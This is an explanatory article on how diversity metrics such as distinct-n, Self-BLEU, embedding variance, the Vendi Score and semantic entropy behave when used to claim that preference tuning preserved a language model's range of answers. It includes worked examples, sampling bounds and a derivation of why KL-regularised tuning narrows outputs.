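# Can diversity metrics show that preference tuning kept a language model's range?

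## What range means and how the standard metrics measure it

A diversity metric is a formula that takes a set of texts and returns a single number for how much they differ. Computational linguists wrote several of the best-known ones for the chatbots and text generators of the 2010s, which kept repeating themselves. Developers of large language models now use the same formulas to show that a model can still give many different answers after they have trained it to give answers people like. Whether a number can support that claim depends on what the formula computes and which of several meanings of "many different answers" is intended.

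### From base model to assistant

A large language model first learns to predict text. In pretraining, it processes trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), and training raises the probability it assigns to the actual next token. The result is the base model, which can continue a document in any of the ways that similar documents continue. Given only a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

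Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Most developers start it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. Preference tuning comes next and uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict those judgements. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from a check that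 a program can run, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. RLVR doesn't use preference judgements, but it can also narrow what a model produces.

The open Olmo 3 models give an idea of how much data each training stage uses. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), the base model was trained on about six trillion tokens. To make the "Think" version, its developers fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, ran DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and then trained it with verifiable rewards on about 105,000 prompts. They released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage, so outsiders can compare the stages.

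Reinforcement learning has a pull towards sameness built into it. If the only goal is a high reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, a point that Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, make in their account of the method. The usual counterweight is a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before this stage. Training then maximises

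$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In theory the penalty should keep some of the earlier model's variety. Not everyone applies it: the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 has no such term.

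Users noticed early that models' outputs were too similar. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* gathers their complaints under a name that comes from image generators which had shrunk to a few near-identical pictures. Prose from different prompts sounds alike, and some models refuse to write poems that don't rhyme, or drift back into rhyme halfway. Social scientists who want a model to stand in for a varied population get too little variation. Raising the sampling temperature, which normally makes a model's choices more random, stops producing real alternatives. This matters in practice because a common way to get a hard problem right is to sample many solutions and take the majority answer, which doesn't help if the samples are all the same. The essay is a list of observations rather than an experiment, but measurements at successive checkpoints mostly find a narrowing. It also offers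 a good reason why the problem persisted. Readers can see the gain in quality in a single answer, but they can see the loss of variety only by comparing many answers, which is why there is interest in metrics.

### What range is

Range is the set of distinct acceptable answers a model can produce, together with how often it produces each. "Distinct" has no meaning until someone names an axis, such as viewpoint, strategy or style. An axis works as a sorting rule: it assigns every acceptable answer to a category $k$. For a prompt $x$, the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer of kind $k$ is

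$$P(k\mid x)=\sum_{y\ \text{acceptable, of kind } k} p(y\mid x),$$

and the range on that axis is the list of these probabilities. They may sum to less than one, because the remainder goes to answers that are wrong or unusable.

Shypula and colleagues use the same two parts in a test on computer programs. A program is valid if it runs without error on every test input, and two valid programs count as the same if they return identical outputs. The validity condition matters because, as they put it, "random tokens are maximally diverse but utterly useless". The rule for sameness ignores how a program does its work, so two programs that sort a list by different methods count as the same. It therefore suits questions about what programs do, but not questions about the strategies they use.

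Even with an axis fixed, "range" can mean four different things. One is variety across samples for a single prompt, which can be measured by asking the same question sixteen times and comparing the answers. Karouzos and colleagues do this, computing each metric for each prompt and then averaging. Another is variety across prompts, where each prompt gets one answer and all the answers are compared with each other. A model can have the first kind of variety but lack the second. For example, it might write sixteen quite different stories for every prompt and still name the heroine Elara in half of all its stories. Robert Kirk and colleagues, whose work Karouzos and colleagues summarise, found that RLHF reduced both kinds.

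The other two meanings depend on what the prompt asks for. Default range is the variety a model produces when the prompt doesn't request a particular kind of answer. Steerable range is the variety it can produce when someone requests each kind by name. In the complaint about poems, a model that rhymes whenever somebody asks for "a poem" has a narrow default range of verse forms. If it also rhymes when asked for free verse, it has lost steerable range too. Which loss matters more depends on the user. A novelist who knows what she wants can ask for it, so steerable range matters more to her. Most people who ask a chatbot about a political question don't request views they haven't heard of, so they see only the default range.

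### What a certificate has to rule out

Call a measurement a certificate if it entitles a developer to say that tuning left range intact. To do that it has to rule out a loss on a named axis, to a stated tolerance, against a stated baseline. One way to write the condition is

$$P_{\text{tuned}}(k\mid x)\;\ge\;(1-\tau)\,P_{\text{baseline}}(k\mid x)$$

for every kind of answer $k$ that the baseline produces with at least some minimum probability. Suppose the baseline argues against a policy in 20% of its answers and the tolerance $\tau$ is a quarter. Then a tuned model that does so 16% of the time passes, and one at 12% fails, whatever happened to its vocabulary. A developer could defend another rule, for instance a fixed floor for every viewpoint. Without some rule, though, "kept its range" has no content that a measurement could contradict.

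Choosing the baseline takes as much care as choosing the tolerance. Comparing the tuned model with the base model covers all of post-training, but base models also produce a lot of nonsense that isn't worth keeping. Comparing it with the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) isolates the effect of preference tuning, but leaves out anything lost during SFT. A human baseline instead tests whether the model was ever as varied as people are.

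A diversity metric can be wrong in two ways. In a false pass, the score holds steady or rises while range on the named axis shrinks. In a false alarm, the score falls even though the model still gives every acceptable kind of answer it gave before. None of the standard metrics was designed to certify that a model kept its range, and the original purpose of each explains much about which error it is prone to.

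### Counting words: distinct-n, EAD and Self-BLEU

Distinct-n comes from work on dull chatbots. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained dialogue systems on Twitter conversations and film subtitles and found that the systems retreated into stock phrases. On the film data, four sentences, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of all replies. To track progress they counted n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ words:

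$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

The score originally measured variety across prompts, because each system wrote one reply per message and the count covered all the replies together. Researchers now often apply the same ratio, under the same name, to many samples from one prompt, where it measures variety within that prompt's responses.

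The 2015 results from Li and colleagues already show two limits of distinct-1. On Twitter data, their best system scored 0.051, compared with 0.023 for the standard one. An older translation-based system scored 0.098, but human judges preferred the new system's replies. Li and colleagues also note in a footnote that a further diversity technique produced more varied words without more varied meaning, such as "I haven't a clue" in place of "I don't know".

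A more mechanical flaw is that distinct-n falls as texts get longer. Each additional word adds one to the total, but adds to the number of different words only if it hasn't occurred before. Psychologists had run into this decades earlier when they used the same ratio to study children's speech. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, corrected it with expectation-adjusted distinct, or EAD. Imagine drawing $C$ words at random from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely words. Any given word fails to appear with probability $((V-1)/V)^C$, so the expected number of different words is $V$ times one minus that. EAD divides the observed number $U$ by this expectation:

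$$\mathrm{EAD}=\frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}.$$

For a short text, the denominator is almost exactly $C$, so EAD nearly equals distinct-1. The correction matters only when $C$ is no longer tiny relative to $V$. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real words are far from equally likely, and on Twitter data their corrected score still fell with length. They compared both scores with crowdworkers' diversity ratings for ten dialogue systems. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.42 for the old score and 0.62 for the new one on everyday dialogues, and 0.62 and 0.65 on film subtitles. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) uses the two-word version of EAD to test whether synthetic passages draw on a smaller stock of phrases than real ones, which a phrase count is well suited to measure.

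Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a generated set repeat one another. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many word sequences a text shares with one or more reference texts. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) adapted BLEU in *Texygen* by scoring each text $s$ in a generated set $S$ with the other texts as references, then averaging the scores.

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{BLEU}(s,\;S\setminus\{s\})$$

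A higher value means less variety. Zhu and colleagues wanted to detect gross repetition in the output of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates text and another is trained to distinguish it from real text. Such generators tend to produce only a handful of different outputs. With sequences of up to five words, a GAN called LeakGAN scored 0.780, against 0.408 for an ordinary language model. The score does detect gross repetition, but it compares every text with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of texts. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) calls it intractable for large collections.

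### Distances between answers

These metrics all count words, so they treat a paraphrase as a new answer. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, separate variation in how something is said (form diversity) from variation in what is said (content diversity). They illustrate the difference with two sets of replies to the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" One set ranges from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?" The other consists of "Not much", "It was pretty dull", "Very little, it was uneventful" and two similar replies. Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies in content.

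Tevet and Berant also set out a general recipe: take any function that scores how similar two sentences are, average it over all pairs in the set, and reverse the sign. Most current work plugs in sentence embeddings. An embedding model converts a sentence into a long list of numbers, a vector, and its makers train it so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. With $K$ answers and vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$ of length one, Karouzos and colleagues compute

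$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j),$$

which is 0 when all the vectors coincide and 1 when they are on average at right angles.

People speak of this quantity as embedding variance, and for vectors of length one the phrase is exact. The cosine distance $1-\cos(e_i,e_j)$ is half the squared straight-line distance between the two vectors. The squared distances over all pairs sum to $K$ times the summed squared distances from the average vector $\bar e$. Putting the two facts together gives

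$$D=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2,$$

the ordinary sample variance, added up over all dimensions. A related score that Tevet and Berant mention first groups the vectors into clusters and then adds up the squared distances to each cluster's centre. With a single cluster, that is the same sum before division by $K-1$.

Mean pairwise distance therefore behaves like any variance, including in one way that concerned Friedman and Dieng (2022) in *The Vendi Score*: each doubling of the number of distinct kinds raises it by less than the one before. If a large sample divides evenly into $m$ completely dissimilar kinds, two random members belong to different kinds with probability of about $1-1/m$, so the average distance is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. Friedman and Dieng borrowed a remedy from ecology, where one standard measure of biodiversity is the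 exponential of the entropy of the species distribution. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, is zero if one species makes up the whole population and largest if all are equally common. Its exponential is an effective number of species.

Texts don't arrive sorted into species, so the Vendi Score works from similarities. Put the similarity of every pair of items into an $n\times n$ matrix $K$ with ones on the diagonal, divide by $n$, and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, which describe how the set's variation splits up among independent directions. Then

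$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

A set of identical items scores 1, and a set of $n$ wholly dissimilar items scores $n$. Ninety blue diamonds and ten yellow squares score 1.38 if the similarity between the two kinds is zero. The paper tests the score on generated molecules and images as well as text. It recommends using the score alongside a measure of quality, because the score uses no reference data and so can't distinguish good variety from bad.

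*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula with an order $q$ that sets how much rare kinds count. Lower orders give them more weight, and $q=1$ is the original score. For the diamonds and squares, the effective number is 1.90 at $q=0.1$ and 1.11 at infinite order. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for catching duplicates. The choice matters to an auditor concerned about minority viewpoints, because the original score barely rises when a kind of answer appears once in a hundred samples.

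The user also chooses the similarity function. Karouzos and colleagues compute the Vendi Score from the same embeddings as their mean pairwise distance, and they point out that agreement between the two metrics is therefore not independent confirmation.

### Two scores with the name "multimodality"

In statistics a mode is a peak in a distribution, and a multimodal distribution has several. The classic test dates from 1985. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, take the cumulative distribution of a sample, $F_N(x)$, which gives the share of data points at or below each value $x$, and look for the single-peaked distribution that fits it best. The dip is the largest gap that remains:

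$$\text{dip}=\min_{H\ \text{single-peaked}}\ \Big(\max_{x}\ \big|H(x)-F_N(x)\big|\Big).$$

Here $H$ runs over the cumulative distributions that have a single peak. A large dip is evidence of more than one peak, but how large it must be depends on the sample size. *Z-Dip* (2025) tries to remove this dependence by standardising the statistic.

The dip test has two limitations when applied to a language model's answers. According to R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*, the alternative to a single peak is "at least bimodal", so the test can't tell two peaks from six, and a model that lost four of its six would still pass. The test also works only on one-dimensional data, whereas an embedding has hundreds of dimensions. Clustering methods that rely on the test first project the data onto a line, as *Extension of the Dip-test Repertoire* (2023) explains, and whether two groups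 of answers still look separate depends on the line. Researchers on image GANs used a simpler method, running a classifier over the generated images and counting the different labels it assigned. This requires labels in advance, which Friedman and Dieng regard as a drawback, but it is more of an advantage for checking range on a named axis, because the labels define that axis.

Research on computer-generated human movement uses the word "multimodality" differently. *Action2Motion* (2020) generates many motions of each type, such as walking or throwing, and reports two numbers. "Diversity" is the variation across all types. "Multimodality" is the variation within one type, calculated by pairing motions from two random subsets of that type and averaging the distances between the pairs. *Audio2Gestures* (2021) does much the same with twenty sets of gestures for one audio clip, and the survey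 *Motion Generation* (2025) describes multimodality as the distance between motions from the same prompt. Applied to text, this score is mean pairwise distance. It doesn't detect peaks, so answers spread evenly over a wide area can score as high as answers in two tight groups.

The motion researchers make two sound points that text researchers often leave out. *Action2Motion* calls a result better only if its score is closer to the score of real motions, so a higher score can be worse. *Audio2Gestures* warns that invalid motions raise the score. Both points apply to text, where a model whose answers are partly gibberish will score high on multimodality.

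### Semantic entropy

Of all the standard metrics, semantic entropy looks the most like a measure of range, since it sorts answers by meaning before it counts them. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, designed it for question answering, to find out when a model doesn't know the answer. The procedure has three steps. Sample several answers to a question. Group the answers that mean the same thing, where two answers mean the same if each one entails the other in the context of the question. Then add up the probabilities within each group $c$ and take the entropy over groups:

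$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x),\qquad p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x).$$

Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the raw strings is 0.94. Merging "Paris" and "It's Paris" into one group with probability 0.9 lowers it to 0.33. A smaller language model judges entailment. On 300 answers that they labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

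In a follow-up in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) narrowed the aim to detecting confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that asking the same question again gives a different answer. They added a discrete version for models that don't reveal their probabilities, in which $p(c\mid x)$ is the share of samples that fall in group $c$. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy without the grouping.

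In this work, high semantic entropy is a sign that a model may have its facts wrong. Using the score to show that a model kept its range means treating high entropy as good. That can make sense on a contested question, but the formula doesn't distinguish several defensible views from several wild guesses. If tuning stops a model from wrongly guessing "London", its semantic entropy falls even though it has lost no acceptable answer, so the drop is a false alarm about lost range.

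The grouping requires judgement. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave "1998" while others gave "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged the model as uncertain. Long answers are harder to group, since two essays may agree on four points and differ on a fifth. For biographies, the researchers first had to break the text into single claims and turn each claim back into a question.

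Karouzos and colleagues also use entailment, but without grouping the answers. For each pair of answers, a classifier estimates the probability that one entails the other and the probability that one contradicts the other. They subtract the second probability from the first, average the result over both directions and all pairs, and subtract that average from one. A score near 0 means the answers imply one another, near 1 means they are unrelated, and above 1 means they contradict each other on balance. The score at least registers disagreement, but they add that they can't tell whether such contradictions reflect a variety of stances or incoherence.

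### Four answers on compulsory voting

A small case shows how the formulas behave side by side. Suppose a model answers the question "Should voting be compulsory?" four times:

- A: Yes, it raises turnout.
- B: Yes, more people would vote.
- C: Yes, voting is a duty.
- D: No, abstaining is a right.

There are 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 19 words. "Yes" appears three times and "is" and "a" twice each, so 15 words are different and distinct-1 is 15/19 = 0.79. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the EAD correction leaves the score at 0.79 at this length.

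To compute the entropy, we first group the answers by meaning. A and B make the same point, while C and D each make a different one, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. With natural logarithms, each group contributes about 0.35, and the entropy is 1.04. If we group by stance instead, three answers are for and one is against, and the entropy is 0.56.

Embedding models are impractical to run by hand, so this example of pairwise distance uses vectors that record which words occur in each answer, a crude version that Tevet and Berant also test. The cosine of two answers is the number of words they share, divided by the square root of the product of their lengths. A and B share only "yes", so their cosine is 1/√20 = 0.22, and A and C have the same cosine for the same reason. B and C also share only "yes", which gives 1/5 = 0.20. C and D share "is" and "a", which gives 2/5 = 0.40. The other two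 pairs share nothing. The average cosine over the six pairs is 0.17, so the mean distance is 0.83. By this measure, the two most similar answers are C and D, although one defends compulsory voting and the other rejects it.

Now suppose that after preference tuning the model still gives A, B and C but replaces D with "Certainly, governments need broad mandates." Every word in that answer is new to the set, and so is its argument.

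| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Mean pairwise distance (shared words) | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Entropy, answers grouped by meaning | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Entropy, answers grouped by stance | 0.56 | 0 |

The only opposing view is gone, yet two of the scores went up. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't reveal the loss, because the new answer forms its own group just as the old one did, so that score stays at 1.04. An unchanged score is correct for the range of reasons, since the model offered three before and offers three now, but wrong for the range of viewpoints, which has narrowed.

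The Vendi Score can rise or fall depending on the similarity function. It rises from 3.71 to 3.87 when similarity is based on shared words, but falls from 1.75 to 1 when two answers have a similarity of 1 if they take the same side and 0 if they don't.

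## What a diversity score can and cannot prove mathematically

The result in the compulsory-voting example can also occur with more than four answers. Simple arithmetic shows how any score that sums up a model's answers in a single number can hold steady while a view disappears. Similar arithmetic gives the number of answers an auditor must read before a view's absence is meaningful evidence that the model has lost it. A short derivation from the training objective shows why preference tuning can squeeze out minority views, whose loss barely changes most scores.

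### From answers to a number

A score reaches its value in two steps. A function $\phi$ turns each answer $y_i$ into something a computer can compare, such as a list of words, an embedding vector or a cluster label. A formula $f$ then turns the whole collection into one number:

$$S=f\big(\phi(y_1),\dots,\phi(y_n)\big).$$

If $\phi$ maps two answers to the same value, swapping one for the other can't change $S$, however different they look to a reader. $\phi$ can also preserve differences that don't matter. Parikh (2026) found this in a pilot comparison of language models for *The One-Word Census*. By a score based on the spread of embeddings, ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the most distinctive content of any model, but inspection showed that the distance came from wordiness and formatting. When Parikh asked for one-word answers and compared them exactly, ERNIE was in the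 more conformist half of the panel and gave no answer that was unique to it.

Even with a perfect $\phi$, the formula would still lose information. Suppose a judge labels the stance of every answer without error, and the only stances are for and against compulsory voting. Model A argues for it 90% of the time, and model B argues against it 90% of the time. Any formula that gives each model a single number must either tie them or score one higher. So in at least one direction, tuning one model into the other would leave the score unchanged or raise it, even though one stance fell from 90% to 10%. If a score is computed from one model at a time, the fact that it didn't fall therefore can't certify range. The certificate condition set out earlier avoids this problem because it compares the two models stance by stance.

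Entropy gives the two models the same score. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of biodiversity measures, calls entropy symmetric because shuffling the shares among the species leaves its value unchanged. It also defines absence-invariance, which entropy satisfies because adding a species with a share of zero doesn't change the value. Both properties make sense for counting species, since a biodiversity measure shouldn't favor one species over another. They are awkward for an auditor because the value is the same whether a view vanished during tuning or never existed.

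### Losing a view without losing points

A diversity score can rise even when tuning removes a view. For example, a model's answers on compulsory voting might be 70% for, 28% against and 2% proposing something else, such as a public holiday on election day. The entropy is 0.684 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the shares after tuning are 50%, 50% and 0%, the entropy is 0.693 nats. It rises because losing the third view removes only 0.078 nats, while evening out the two large views adds 0.087. The effective number of views rises from 1.98 to 2.00, which makes it look as if the model kept every view.

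Embedding variance has a similar weakness. Let a view have share $p$, and let $d$ be the distance between the average vector of that view's answers and the average vector of all the others. The total variance is then

$$V=(1-p)\,V_{\text{others}}+p\,V_{\text{view}}+p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

The last term is the variance that comes from the view's distance from the other answers. With $p=0.02$ and $d=1$, it is 0.0196. Two vectors of length one at that distance have a cosine of 0.5, so this is a generous gap. If each group has a variance of 0.30, the total is about 0.32. Deleting the view lowers the total to 0.30, but the remaining answers can make up the difference by lying about 3% further from their average, which slightly looser wording could cause. If the embedding model places the view only half as far away, the term drops to 0.0049.

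Average distance can also be high when outputs cluster at a few extremes. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) compares two ways of placing sixteen points in a square. Putting four points on each corner gave an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible value, while spreading them over the whole square gave 0.71. A model that produced only four very different slogans could therefore score higher than one whose outputs were spread across the range between them.

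Mironov and Prokhorenkova found a flaw in each of the fourteen diversity measures they reviewed. In their example for the Vendi Score, they moved one of three points on a circle further from both of the others, and the score fell from 1.941 to 1.916. It fell because the moved point was already more than a right angle from one of the others, and reversing a vector's direction doesn't change the eigenvalues used to compute the score. Answers to a single prompt usually have positive cosines, so an auditor will seldom meet this exact case, but it shows that even the better formulas can give a lower score when items become more different.

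Their paper proposes three requirements for a good measure. The score should rise when any distance rises, it should be lower with a duplicate than with any new item in its place, and it should change smoothly. No existing measure meets all three. They constructed two that do, but computing either is NP-hard, so neither is practical for large sets. Even a fast version would not solve the problem of models A and B, because the requirements concern only how far apart the answers are, not which answers they are.

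Counting clusters avoids some of this, since two slogans stay two clusters however far apart they are. But the count is three whether the clusters hold 34%, 33% and 33% of the answers or 98%, 1% and 1%. It also doesn't detect narrowing within a cluster. Suppose answers against compulsory voting used to draw on liberty, cost and the problem of uninformed voters, and now draw only on liberty. If they all formed one cluster before, they still do. Whether they formed one cluster depends on a setting. Mironov and Prokhorenkova make this point about a measure that counts how many items can all lie more than a distance $t$ apart. If $t$ is too large, every collection scores 1, and if it is too small, the score is just the number of distinct items.

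### What a sample can miss

These examples assume the shares are known. An auditor has to estimate them from samples, and small samples often miss rare views. If a model expresses a view with probability $p$, the probability that none of $n$ independent answers expresses it is $(1-p)^n$. For a view expressed 2% of the time and ten answers, that probability is $0.98^{10}=0.82$. To have a 95% chance of seeing the view at least once, the auditor needs 149 answers, because $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.98=148.3$.

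Solving the same equation for $p$ gives the rule of three. If a view doesn't appear in $n$ answers, the largest share compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$, this share is roughly $3/n$. After 100 answers without the view, its share could still be 3%. After ten, the approximation is rough, and the exact limit is 26%. An auditor who reads ten answers from the base model and ten from the tuned one, and finds no third view in either set, has learned almost nothing about whether tuning removed it. Pooling ten answers from each of a hundred prompts helps to estimate the view's average rate, but it doesn't show which prompts lost the view.

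The problem gets worse as the number of kinds grows. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes that "unseen types are easily mistaken for nonexistent types" and gives the expected number of unseen types as $K(1-1/K)^n$ when $K$ types are equally likely and $n$ samples are drawn. With fifty kinds of answer at 2% each, ten samples leave about 41 unseen on average. Even 149 samples leave between two and three unseen, although each kind has a 95% chance of turning up.

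Missing kinds also distort the scores. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the discrete version of semantic entropy is too low when the sample is small, as statistical theory predicts. A standard approximation for the shortfall is $(k-1)/2n$ nats, for $k$ kinds and $n$ samples. With three views and 100 answers, it is 0.01 nats, slightly more than the gap between 0.684 and 0.693 in the example above. A model with more rare kinds has a larger shortfall, so small samples tend to understate how much variety a base model had before tuning.

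The Vendi Score can keep rising as the number of samples grows. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) reports that on ImageNet photographs, with a similarity function called a Gaussian kernel, the score was still rising noticeably at 20,000 samples. It levels off more readily with cosine similarity between embeddings, because the vectors have a fixed number of dimensions. A comparison between two models still needs the same number of samples from each.

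Repeats in a sample also help estimate how many different outputs a model can produce. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although the year has 365 days. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used this effect to test how many different images a generator can make. If it chooses evenly among $N$ images, a batch of $M$ contains a repeat with probability of about $1-e^{-M^2/2N}$, which passes one half when $M$ is about $1.2\sqrt N$. The tester draws a batch, has a program find the twenty most similar pairs, checks those pairs by eye for duplicates, and repeats with new batches. If batches of size $s$ often contain duplicates, the generator can probably make no more than about $s^2$ different images.

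Two face generators produced duplicates in at least half of all batches of about 400, which suggests that each can produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. Their training set had more than 200,000. A third face generator produced duplicates that often only when batches reached 1,000, which suggests about a million distinct faces. For some categories, such as cars and frogs, a generator of small everyday pictures produced duplicates in batches of only 50.

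The result is an upper bound, and an uneven distribution can make it misleadingly low. A generator that produces one image 10% of the time will probably repeat it within twenty samples, even if it can produce millions of others. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness is itself a failure. For language models, the test suits open-ended choices, such as plots or invented names. It is useless for stances, because if only three are possible, any four answers must contain a repeat. A lack of repeats also proves little, because gibberish rarely repeats.

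The theory that prompted the test shows more broadly that a model with a small range of outputs can still score well with a limited evaluator. In a GAN, the evaluator is the network that judges the generator's output. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a generator with a fairly small stock of images can get close to the best possible score from an evaluator of limited size, and that the number of images it needs grows only a little faster than the evaluator does. Arora, Risteski and Zhang, in *Do GANs learn the distribution?*, proved that adding an encoder doesn't remove this weakness.

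Good–Turing estimation estimates the probability that the next answer will be of a kind not yet seen. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and gave Alan Turing most of the credit. The estimate is the share of samples whose kind occurs exactly once. If 100 answers contain 70 for, 28 against and two different proposals that each appear once, the estimated probability of something new is 2%. If they contain 70 for and 30 against, the estimate is zero, though the rule of three still allows a probability of up to 3%.

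*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee for this estimate. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no larger than

$$\frac1N+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}.$$

At 95% confidence and 100 answers, the limit on the error is 0.52, which is too large to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.02 takes about 64,000 answers. This limit covers the worst case, and the real error will usually be much smaller, but a certificate can't assume that it is.

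*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) extrapolates further, using a smoothed Good–Turing formula to predict how many new items of knowledge a language model would reveal if given a hundred times as many queries. For such long extrapolations, the estimate can't exceed roughly $e^k$ times the number of items already seen, where $k$ is a setting the analyst chooses. The method would be a reasonable way to compare how many items two checkpoints have yet to reveal. But it doesn't identify those items, so it can't show whether the tuned model lost the answers that mattered.

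### What the training objective favours

Weak scores and small samples would matter less if training had no tendency to remove minority views. The usual objective gives reason to expect that it does. With the KL divergence written out for a single prompt, the objective given earlier is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by a constant $Z$ so that the total is one:

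$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. DPO is a different training method with the same optimum.

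Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the reference model expresses two views equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. With $\beta=0.05$, the exponential is $e^2\approx7.4$, and the even split becomes about 88:12. With $\beta=0.01$, it is $e^{10}$, and the split becomes about 22,000 to 1.

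GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that collapse often isn't a training failure, because even a run that solved the problem perfectly would collapse. At $\beta=0.001$, a value they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the worse one. The title is a little stronger than the result, because they also show that the optimum can spread over several good answers if $\beta$ is large enough relative to the reward gaps, although it then keeps more bad answers too.

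When two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential is one, so at the optimum the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is usually the case in RLVR, where every correct answer earns the same reward, so a rare correct method stays exactly as rare relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to answer "1" or "2" at random, with the same reward for either. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, in most cases "1", which the model already favoured. The formula doesn't predict this collapse. A run that settled on "2" alone can't have reached the optimum, so chance events during training must have led to that result. The derivation gives the result of perfect optimisation, and real training can narrow a model further,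 or less if it stops early.

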